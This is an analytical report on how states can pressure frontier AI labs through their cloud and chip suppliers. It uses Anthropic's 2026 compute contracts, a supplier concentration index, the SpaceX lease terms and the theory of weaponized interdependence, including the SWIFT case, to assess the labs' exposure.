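# How states can pressure AI labs through their cloud and computing suppliers

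## What AI labs rent from cloud companies and why it gives governments leverage

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of compute, or processing capacity, which engineers measure in chips, chip-hours or megawatts of data-centre power. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little compute. They rent it, mostly from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres worldwide and rent them out, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

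Each lab also sets its own safety policy, which covers when it will release its models, what safeguards they have and what customers may do with them. Governments sometimes want different rules. They can take this up with the lab or with the companies it rents from, which need to keep government contracts and obtain licences and building permits.

### What it takes to train and run a model

To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Every answer the model then gives a user takes further computation, which engineers call inference. A lab therefore needs compute both to build a model and to keep it running for users. If it lost its compute overnight, work on the next model would stop and so would the products it already sells.

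According to the US Federal Trade Commission staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), both stages require chips that do many calculations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own, called TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively. A large training run splits the work across many chips that must exchange results quickly, so the data centre needs specialised networking. It also needs heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. Before any of this can be installed, the developer of the site has to find land, get permits and construct the building.

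AI labs rent computing power partly because owning it is so expensive. FTC staff cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that training a model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected this to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that fixed costs on this scale favour firms that can pay from their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Renting is also faster, since a cloud customer can assemble in seconds what might take months to build. And in January 2025, the only way to use the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft designed was to rent them from those companies.

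AI labs have few companies to rent computing from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate compares chips by their rated speed, which is only a rough guide to useful work. Meta is also not a major cloud company, so labs have fewer options among the five than the figure suggests. OpenAI's compute has come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. By October 2026 Anthropic was also renting from Microsoft and SpaceX, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

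These are long commitments. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money even if its customers use little, while many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. If a government frightens customers away, the lab must still pay for the computing it has committed to rent.

### Four roles for one supplier

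A cloud company is often more than a landlord to the lab it houses. Amazon plays four roles for Anthropic.

Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and designs some of the chips that provide it, called Trainium. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, Fortune (2026) reported. Using Trainium makes it harder to leave Amazon, since software for one kind of chip does not necessarily run on another. Anthropic spent years building a program that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to avoid relying on any one of them.

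Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, putting in about $8 billion from 2023 onward and more later. By the end of September 2026 it valued its holding at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compared the companies' securities filings. Finally, Amazon resells Claude to its own cloud customers. Amazon and Google together brought in 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), and cloud partners brought in 48% in the first nine months of 2026.

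In each role, the supplier could withhold something from the lab, though its contracts may not allow it. A cloud provider could suspend service, a chip designer could serve other customers first, an investor could decline to invest more and a reseller could stop offering the model. FTC staff found similar combinations of investment, cloud spending and product deals in the Microsoft–OpenAI and Google–Anthropic partnerships, though not every partnership included every term. In some cases the cloud company received financial and performance data about the lab's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini noted.

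None of this gives Amazon a vote on Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. Cape Fear Advisors reports that caps limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. These arrangements stop a supplier from voting through a change of policy, but they don't protect Anthropic if a supplier cuts off its computing.

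### Direct pressure and pressure through a supplier

Direct pressure is a rule or order that a government addresses to the lab itself. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Commerce later lifted the restrictions. Roytburg (2026) argued in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the episode showed investors the government can shut the company down.

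A government can put pressure on an AI lab by directing an order, threat or request at a company the lab depends on. The clearest example came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counts Amazon and Google among the companies affected. Read literally, the announcement would have made them choose between their military work and renting computers to Anthropic. Duffy argues that neither of the statutes Hegseth might have relied on authorises such a broad demand.

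Governments can apply this pressure without announcing it. For example, an official might call a cloud company about a contract renewal and mention in passing that the department is unhappy with an AI lab that is one of the company's customers. Nobody has issued an order, and the lab may never learn of the call.

The same month, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. This is a borderline case because the government was acting as a customer taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic lost revenue but kept its compute.

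Pressure through suppliers deserves separate treatment for two reasons. First, a lab that receives an order can choose to comply, negotiate or go to court, even if all its options are bad, whereas a cloud company that gives in to pressure can cut off the lab's service without the lab's consent. Second, a supplier may care much less than the lab does about the policy at stake. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Amazon equals about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, so Amazon could afford to lose that income. But cutting off Anthropic would also damage Amazon's investment in the lab, which is worth far more than the rent. SpaceX relies more heavily on the income, with a commitment from Anthropic equal to 63% of its revenue. It is hard to know in advance which of these interests would prevail under real pressure.

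### Who should set the limits

Lab independence here means a lab's ability to set and keep its own safety policy when a state wants a different one. Independence is a matter of degree and does not exempt a lab from the law. A lab whose board no supplier controls can still lack independence if it would have to drop a safety rule to keep its servers running.

States have wanted labs to loosen their rules in some cases and tighten them in others. In the February dispute, the Pentagon wanted a looser policy from Anthropic, which was refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department wanted tighter limits than Anthropic had set on who could use its newest models. People who support a lab when it resists a demand to loosen its rules may well want the government to win when the lab is about to release something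 dangerous. Some proposals for regulating AI also rely on compute providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines these companies as intermediaries for regulators, including how they might verify customers' identities, keep records and classify the work that customers run.

The case for state authority starts with accountability. Elected governments answer to voters for national security, while a lab's executives answer to a board. Governments also hold intelligence that no lab has. Marciniak calls it private governance when a company's contractual and technical decisions set conditions that other people can hardly negotiate, and a model provider's list of acceptable uses can fit that description. Duffy, who is otherwise fiercely critical of the Pentagon, agrees that a company's terms of service should not set the legal limits on AI in war or surveillance, and thinks Congress should.

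The argument for independence is that a supplier should be able to refuse. The people who built a model may know better than a buyer where it fails, and they may think a proposed use is dangerous or unlawful. Safety clauses also depend on the ability to refuse. Shortly after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that included limits, and Duffy observes that OpenAI can enforce them only by ending the contract. If the government can punish a supplier for doing so, such limits offer little protection.

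A lab's refusal to sell may do the state serious harm. Before the deadline, one defence official complained about how painful it would be to disentangle Anthropic's tools from the military's systems. That worry is fair, and it supports planning for replacements and perhaps legislation, but it is a much weaker justification for pressuring a lab's cloud supplier. The accountability argument is strongest for laws that a legislature passes in public, and it weakens as the pressure becomes more informal, because voters cannot judge requests they never hear about. The independence argument gives a lab good grounds for declining to sell, but rather poor grounds for ignoring a general law that binds all its competitors.

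### Labs that own their data centres

Google DeepMind does not rent its computing power from an outside company, so a government that wanted to cut it off from its data centres would have to persuade Google, its parent, to do it. Google held roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to the AI chips Google designs, called TPUs. Epoch AI presumes that labs inside larger companies mostly use their parents' compute, though Meta has signed deals to rent some. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, has so much compute that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, a rival.

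The companies that own the computing infrastructure also depend on suppliers. The other large hyperscalers get most of their AI compute from Nvidia chips, and Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them.

A parent company also has more business that a state can threaten. Google sells advertising and cloud services, and it needs competition authorities to approve its larger acquisitions. SpaceX launches rockets under federal licences, and the US government is one of its biggest customers. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) cites SpaceX's listing documents on the need to foster strong relationships, in a passage about the risks government contractors face. An official who dislikes one of Gemini's safeguards could raise it during unrelated talks, and the people deciding how to respond would have to consider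 the whole company's interests. A lab in this position is harder to cut off than one that rents, but it may have less say in whether to resist, so it is unclear whether it is more independent.

Anthropic is moving some way towards owning its computing hardware. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and under a programme called Anthropic Direct it has begun leasing data centres that outside partners find, power and manage. This reduces its reliance on companies that compete with it, though it will still rent data centres from others.

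The first step in judging how exposed a lab is to state pressure is to measure how much it depends on each supplier. The next is to identify the points where a state could cut the lab off or watch it, and the powers that the United States and other governments hold over those points. The two disputes of 2026 give some evidence of how such powers work in practice, and a basis for estimating how much the pressure affects a lab's safety policy. The last step is to test the possible protections: competition law, a wider spread of suppliers, the courts, better contracts and new legislation.

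## Measure how much a lab depends on each supplier

To judge how badly a lab would suffer if a supplier dropped it, an analyst needs to know how much of the lab's compute comes from that supplier and how long the lab would take to replace it. The work has four steps:

1. List every compute contract, with its capacity, total sum, length and exit clause.
2. Work out each supplier's share of the lab's compute. Running capacity is the best basis, but labs rarely publish it by supplier, so money usually has to stand in for it.
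3. Square each share and add up the results. This is the concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A lab with a single supplier scores 1, and a lab that divides its compute equally among ten suppliers scores 0.1.
4. Compare the notice each supplier must give before it leaves with the time the lab would need to replace the capacity.

### An invented example

A hypothetical lab gets 40% of its compute from supplier A, 30% from B, 20% from C and 10% from D. Squaring these shares gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to an index of 0.30. An even split among four suppliers would give 0.25, so this lab's supply is only a little more concentrated than that.

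Suppose A can leave on 90 days' notice and the lab needs a year to replace A's compute. The lab would go without 40% of its compute for about nine months, equivalent to losing all of its compute for 3.6 months (0.4 × 9). If D left on the same terms, the loss would be 0.9 months. If A had to give a full year's notice, the lab would lose no compute, although its index would still be 0.30.

This rough calculation assumes that the replacement all arrives on the last day, though in practice some would come earlier. It also assumes that the supplier honours the notice period, which it might not do under a government order.

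### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic is the easiest lab to measure because it had to report its commitments before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. It published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Reporters worked from different versions, and the table below combines them.

Most of the dollar figures come from Cape Fear Advisors and Kahn. Kahn reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Microsoft. Subtracting the known contracts from those totals leaves about $38 billion for Microsoft and $40 billion for Lambda, a smaller cloud company. Both results are approximate because the subtraction mixes versions of the prospectus. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Microsoft's original contract, from November 2025, was for $30 billion.

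| Supplier | Money committed | Reported capacity | Length | Exit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | Reports differ | About 7 years | No 90-day exit |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | About 325,000 GPUs in June, more since | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Up to 5 GW | 10 years | No 90-day exit |
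| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | A campus in West Virginia | 6 years | Nscale must find financing |
| Lambda | About $40 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic may cancel $34.9 billion of it |
| Microsoft | About $38 billion | Not reported | Not reported | No 90-day exit |
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | Over $160 billion | About 3.5 GW, jointly with Google | 5-year leases | No 90-day exit |

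The finance site inter.capital lists about 3.5 GW of capacity for Google and Broadcom together, for 2027 to 2031. Broadcom is a chip company that supplies Google's TPUs. In April 2026, when Google agreed to invest more in Anthropic, press reports gave a figure of 5 GW over five years from Google's cloud. Both figures concern Google's chips and cover much the same years, so adding them could count some of the capacity twice. It is safer to record 3.5 GW as the lower figure and 5 GW as the higher one.

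The two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, are less certain sources of compute than the sums suggest. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Nscale, a British firm, as about to list in New York itself. Patience, an industry analyst, noted on the day Anthropic listed that Nscale had yet to find the financing its contract depends on. Lambda had already missed a deadline to secure the lease on a site, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel.

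Anthropic also has smaller contracts, including $6.8 billion with CoreWeave and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, about $11.6 billion over seven years with Akamai. The firm's *Anthropic, Adding It Up* also lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, a data-centre developer that will deliver the capacity during 2027 and 2028.

Leased sites like this one are hard to assign to a single supplier. One company may own the building, another the chips and a third the power plant, while a fourth runs the site. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Fluidstack develops and operates data centres for Anthropic, and that some planned sites will depend on their own gas-fired generators. If any one of a site's suppliers withdrew, the site might stop working, so an analyst should list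 it under every company that could shut it down, even though the shares will then add up to more than 100%.

### How $417 billion relates to $895 billion

Reports on Anthropic's prospectus gave very different totals for what the company owes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in "future compute and infrastructure leases". A week later, the amended prospectus listed about $895.4 billion in commitments of every kind, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

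The smaller figure, $417 billion, seems to cover only leases, in which Anthropic rents particular chips, buildings or power equipment. Most of the rest would then be cloud services, in which Anthropic buys computing from a provider that decides which machines to use. Kahn's figure for cloud purchases was at least $475 billion, and adding the two gives $892 billion, very close to the full total. This breakdown is a reconstruction from press reports. Global Data Center Hub warns that some of the prospectus's measures overlap, so the close match could be partly luck.

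Forlini reports that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025, but this conflicts with the figures in Global Data Center Hub. Those show about $50 billion of leases that had not yet started and $55 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025. By 30 June 2026, the leases had grown to $321 billion and the purchase commitments to $266 billion, and Anthropic added about $245 billion more after that. Most of its commitments are therefore less than a year old.

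Forlini's own total of up to $567 billion includes a further $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Global Data Center Hub identifies this as an estimate for TPUs that Anthropic left out of its table of commitments.

The last amendment raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and about half will still be outstanding at the end of 2030. Much of the money is for data centres that have not been built. The total is therefore a poor guide to which suppliers could hurt Anthropic next month.

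### The SpaceX lease

Anthropic announced its first deal with SpaceX on 6 May 2026. Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic did not state the price, length or exit terms in the announcement, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a comparison of what each company disclosed.

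SpaceX published the terms two weeks later, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which also allows "either party" to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The headline figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total for the full three years.

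Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then described a much shorter deal, a 180-day lease with a 90-day right to cancel on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He wrote that SpaceX proposed the short term because "we might need it back at some point". He also promised Anthropic a reasonable off-ramp.

SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, helps reconcile the two accounts. Neither company could give notice during the first three months, and notice would then run for 90 days, so the deal would last at least about 180 days. If neither company cancelled, it would end in May 2029. The terms in the prospectus do not support The Next Web's interpretation of Musk's comments, which was that the 90 days would begin only after the 180 had passed.

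Musk has also asserted a right to reclaim the compute, but no published contract contains one. The full agreements are not public because SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that it did not have to file them, partly because either side could leave so easily. Under the disclosed terms, SpaceX and Anthropic can each leave with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told the SEC that either could do so "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX could therefore give notice and take the compute back because it needs the chips, dislikes Anthropic or wants to please a government. The unpublished text might contain a faster right of recall, but there is no public evidence of one.

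The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic's October prospectus puts it at up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. There are now at least two agreements. Neither side can cancel the first until January 2027 or the second until March 2027, after which the 90-day exit applies again. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX could therefore remove Anthropic from the first group of machines by early April 2027 and from the second by the end of May.

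### Anthropic's shares and index

Among the six cloud suppliers in the table, excluding Broadcom's leases, Google accounts for 26% of the money committed, SpaceX 25%, Amazon 23%, Nscale 9%, Lambda 9% and Microsoft 8%. The index is about 0.21, close to the value for five equal suppliers, so Anthropic looks well diversified on this measure.

If Bloomberg is right, however, about half of Anthropic's current compute spending goes to SpaceX. In October, Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. That is about $5.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the same quarter at $9.9 billion.

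A supplier with a 51% share contributes 0.26 to the index by itself. The total would be close to 0.50 if one other company provided all the rest, and a more realistic mix of suppliers would put it between those two figures. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing is probably smaller than its share of the spending. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and the SpaceX lease appears to be the main short-term one.

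The two measures differ because the SpaceX and Amazon contracts are worth roughly the same in total, but SpaceX's covers about three years and Amazon's covers ten. At full delivery Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, compared with averages of about $16.5 billion for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Total commitments are useful for judging how exposed the lab will be around 2030. Current spending is a better basis for judging its exposure in a dispute that starts tomorrow, and running capacity would be better still if Anthropic published it.

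### Two errors that make a lab look safer

People often count announced capacity as if it were already running. Amazon's "up to 5 GW" is a maximum that may take years to reach. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's data centres, puts the lab's capacity from all suppliers at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 5 GW in 2026, rising to more than 15 GW in 2028. Counting Amazon's 5 GW as available today would credit one supplier with as much capacity as Parekh gives for all of Anthropic's suppliers combined in 2026.

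The same mistake distorts the index. Including Nscale and Lambda lowers it to 0.21, but Nscale has not secured its financing and Lambda has no site for most of its contract. The index for the other four suppliers is 0.28. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on such conditions or can be cancelled, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of it after September 2027.

An analyst can also easily mistake one company for two separate supporters when it both invests in a lab and supplies its computing. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion more if it met certain milestones, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon made a similar promise of up to $20 billion. Forkast reports that AMD, which is to supply 2 GW of chips, is also investing up to $5 billion. The index covers only compute, so an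 analyst should note beside each supplier any promised funding that the supplier could also withhold.

Compute suppliers can also overlap. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments for TPUs from Broadcom at over $160 billion. If Broadcom counts as a seventh supplier, the index falls to about 0.18. But Google designs those chips, and if it could stop their delivery, Google and Broadcom should count as one supplier, which raises the index to about 0.27. The right figure depends on contracts between Google and Broadcom that are not public. Google also rents computing from SpaceX for about $920 million a month, so those two suppliers are not fully independent either. Since nearly all the companies in the table are American, an index by country would be close to 1.

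### Notice against replacement time

Global Data Center Hub, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. SpaceX has to give three months' notice before it stops supplying compute. If Anthropic began looking for a replacement the day SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would be short of compute for 9 to 15 months.

If SpaceX provides 40% of Anthropic's computing, somewhat less than its share of the spending, the loss would equal 3.6 to 6 months of Anthropic's total computing. The 40% is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it.

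Anthropic could limit the harm from losing a supplier because it has already ordered a lot of long-term capacity, some of which will arrive during 2027, and its software can move work between different kinds of chip. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers once cheaper capacity is ready, because the lease is expensive and its short notice period lets Anthropic, as well as SpaceX, leave easily.

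But new capacity can replace SpaceX's only if Anthropic does not need it for growth, and Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude reported that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity and reconfiguring systems. The figure would probably be higher now, because the estimate dates from when the lease cost $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic spends about twice the estimated cost on compute in a quarter, so it could probably find the money, but finding the machines would be harder. SpaceX told the SEC that it did not depend on Anthropic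 because a shortage of advanced computing would let it find other customers easily. The same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find another supplier.

Among the suppliers that Anthropic names, only SpaceX has a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Amazon and Google are therefore less able to leave for ordinary commercial reasons. Their contracts may still let them suspend service for other reasons, such as a legal order. An analyst would need to read those clauses before assuming that a ten-year contract guarantees ten years of service.

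### OpenAI and the wider cloud market

OpenAI has published less about its contracts, so this count relies on company announcements and press reports up to February 2026 and leaves out any later deals. The largest contract was with Oracle, for about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. OpenAI had also committed $250 billion to Microsoft and up to $22.4 billion to CoreWeave. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 and added $100 billion to it the following February.

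By these sums, Oracle holds 42% of OpenAI's commitments, Microsoft 35%, Amazon 19% and CoreWeave 3%, which gives an index of about 0.34. The index was about 0.41 before OpenAI and Amazon enlarged their contract, so that deal made OpenAI look noticeably less concentrated, although Amazon will take years to supply what it sold. Amazon also agreed at the time to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft was already a large shareholder, so some of OpenAI's suppliers are also its investors, as is true of Anthropic. OpenAI's index is higher than Anthropic's 0.21, which is also based on total commitments. Neither index measures how much each lab could lose this year.

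General cloud market shares are a poor substitute for this kind of count. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, gave Amazon 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those figures cover every use of the cloud, from company payrolls to video streaming. An analyst who relied on them would rank Microsoft second among Anthropic's suppliers, although it has the smallest commitment of the six cloud companies in the table. The analyst would also leave out SpaceX, which probably receives more of Anthropic's money than any other supplier.

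## Identify where a state can cut off or watch a lab

A supplier that provides half of a lab's compute could do the lab great harm, but a government can exploit this only if it has some power over the supplier. The best-known account of how governments get such power is weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed by studying banks and the internet. An analyst can turn it into a few questions about each of a lab's suppliers.

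### From networks to leverage

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a few hubs come to carry most of a network's traffic. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the links between them. Newcomers tend to join the nodes that already have many links, because a payment system is worth more to a bank when most other banks use it. Big operators also have lower costs and learn faster. Once hubs form, users find it hard to leave, since leaving makes sense only if many others leave too.

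Companies build hubs to make money, usually without considering foreign policy. But every hub is in a country whose government has legal authority over it. Many of the most important hubs are in the United States, which led in the technologies behind the latest wave of globalisation.

A government can do little with its authority over a hub unless it has the laws and agencies to exercise it. With them, it can learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Some markets allow neither. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single point controls the trade.

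### How the United States used SWIFT

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks founded it in 1973. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was only a carrier, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could legally subpoena the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made refusal especially hard. For years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist money, an example of the panopticon effect.

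The United States and the European Union used the chokepoint effect against Iran in 2012. A US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The EU, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned the service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Lifting the ban became a top priority for Iran in the nuclear talks. When the United States threatened SWIFT again in 2018, the EU objected, but SWIFT still removed key Iranian banks, saying publicly that it wanted to keep the financial system stable.

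A state could put pressure on an AI lab through a company the lab relies on, as the United States did to Iran's banks through SWIFT. When SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks in 2018, it said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. A cloud company that dropped a lab to please a government could likewise say that it needed the chips for other customers, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

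### Joint threats

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much a dominant country can demand when it coordinates threats across several economic relationships. For example, a foreign bank that disobeys on a single point might lose access to both dollars and American technology.

In their main model, such joint threats can actually help the target. A buyer who cheats one supplier normally loses only that supplier. If the dominant state gets all the suppliers to drop anyone who cheats any of them, the buyer becomes more trustworthy and can do more business. The state then asks for something in return. The three economists study a harsher arrangement, closer to the AI disputes, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). There, a target that refuses the state's demand loses access to whatever the state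 controls. It complies only if

C ≤ V(with) − V(without)

where C is what compliance costs the target, V(with) is what its business is worth with all its suppliers, and V(without) is what the business is worth after the cut-off. Economists call this the participation constraint. If the state asks for more than the right-hand side, the target does better by refusing.

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives a formula for the harm a state can do by cutting off a share s of what a target buys. The target's loss is proportional to log(1/(1 − s)) and is larger when substitutes are poor. Because the loss rises faster than s, cutting off two suppliers together does more harm than the sum of cutting off each one alone. The formula describes a country's economy, so applying it to a lab is only an illustration.

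The invented lab gets 40% of its compute from supplier A and 30% from supplier B. With the formula's constant set to 1, the lab's loss would be 0.51 if it lost A, 0.36 if it lost B, and 1.20 if it lost both. The loss from both is more than the sum of the other two because the lab would have fewer suppliers left to turn to. Suppose the state wants the lab to drop a safety rule, and dropping it would mean a loss of 1.0. The lab would refuse if the state threatened to cut off only one of the suppliers, but give in if it threatened to cut off both.

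The loss rises steeply as the state approaches full control, from 1.9 when the state can cut off 85% of supply to 3.0 at 95%. A lab could therefore gain a lot of protection from a fairly small source of compute that the state cannot cut off, provided the lab can use it in practice.

When a state pressures a lab through a supplier, the supplier must also find it worthwhile to comply. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so an official who could threaten only one federal contract might well fail to persuade it. An official who could also hold up permits and licences would have a better chance.

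A state that punished Amazon by cancelling cloud contracts would also hurt itself, because its own agencies would have to find another provider. Clayton and colleagues note that a government may carry out a self-damaging threat anyway, to convince future targets that it is serious. It may also do more damage to the target than it wants. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, recalls that US measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which the administration had neither expected nor intended.

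### Four questions for each supplier

An analyst can apply the theory to a lab by asking the same four questions about every supplier:

1. Is it hard to replace?
2. Which state has jurisdiction over it?
3. Does that state have a power it can use?
4. What does the supplier know about the lab?

Comparing notice periods with replacement times shows whether a lab could replace a supplier before losing its service. Jurisdiction can be more complicated, because one state may have authority over the company, another over the data centre and a third over the factory that makes the chips. SWIFT was a Belgian cooperative, but its data centre in Virginia exposed it to American subpoenas.

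*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, applies the theory to countries and concludes that nobody holds a chokepoint over an input that a country can get through several channels. This is true for a lab only if its suppliers are subject to different governments. The US government could threaten Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all at once, even though they are separate suppliers.

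To use a power, a state needs a legal basis, an agency able to apply it and officials willing to accept the consequences. The EU had authority over SWIFT for decades, but according to Farrell and Newman, its divided institutions could act only when the member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, and even then they acted at American urging.

The panopticon effect depends on what a supplier knows about a lab. A cloud provider knows how many chips the lab uses and when. If it also resells the lab's models, it sees part of the lab's sales, and if it is an investor, it may receive financial data. Encryption and the contract determine whether it can read the lab's code or its users' conversations. The state also needs a way to get the information, such as a subpoena or an executive willing to share it.

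Applied to four of Anthropic's suppliers, the test gives these rough answers:

| Supplier | Hard to replace? | Jurisdiction | Examples of government leverage | What it can probably learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Yes, for about a year | US | Launch licences, federal contracts | Capacity used and when |
| Amazon | Yes, partly because of its own chips | US | Military and other federal work | Capacity used, sales through its cloud, perhaps financial data |
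| Google | Yes, partly because of its own chips | US | Federal work, approval of acquisitions | Much the same as Amazon |
| Nscale | Not yet, as it has still to finance its campus | Britain for the company, US for the site | Site permits | Little until the campus opens |

Based on these answers, the US government could probably cut Anthropic off fastest through SpaceX, because of its short notice period. It could watch the company better through Amazon and Google. They resell Anthropic's models, so the government would learn more from them about whether a new model was about to appear than from a supplier that only rents out computing capacity.

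The test does not cover whether the lab would find out about the pressure or could challenge it. Marciniak, who is concerned more with human rights than with state pressure, thinks dependence on a provider is most dangerous when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed. An open order that a judge can review is less dangerous to a lab than a private phone call threatening the same servers.

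### Why compute is easy to control

Governments could also try to control AI through data, software or people, but compute has practical advantages. Sastry and colleagues identified four in 2024. Akimitsu's 2026 study of the AI supply chain, in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes them.

Compute makes a lab easier to watch because it is detectable and quantifiable. A large training run needs a big building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, and anyone with access to the records can count the chips and hours.

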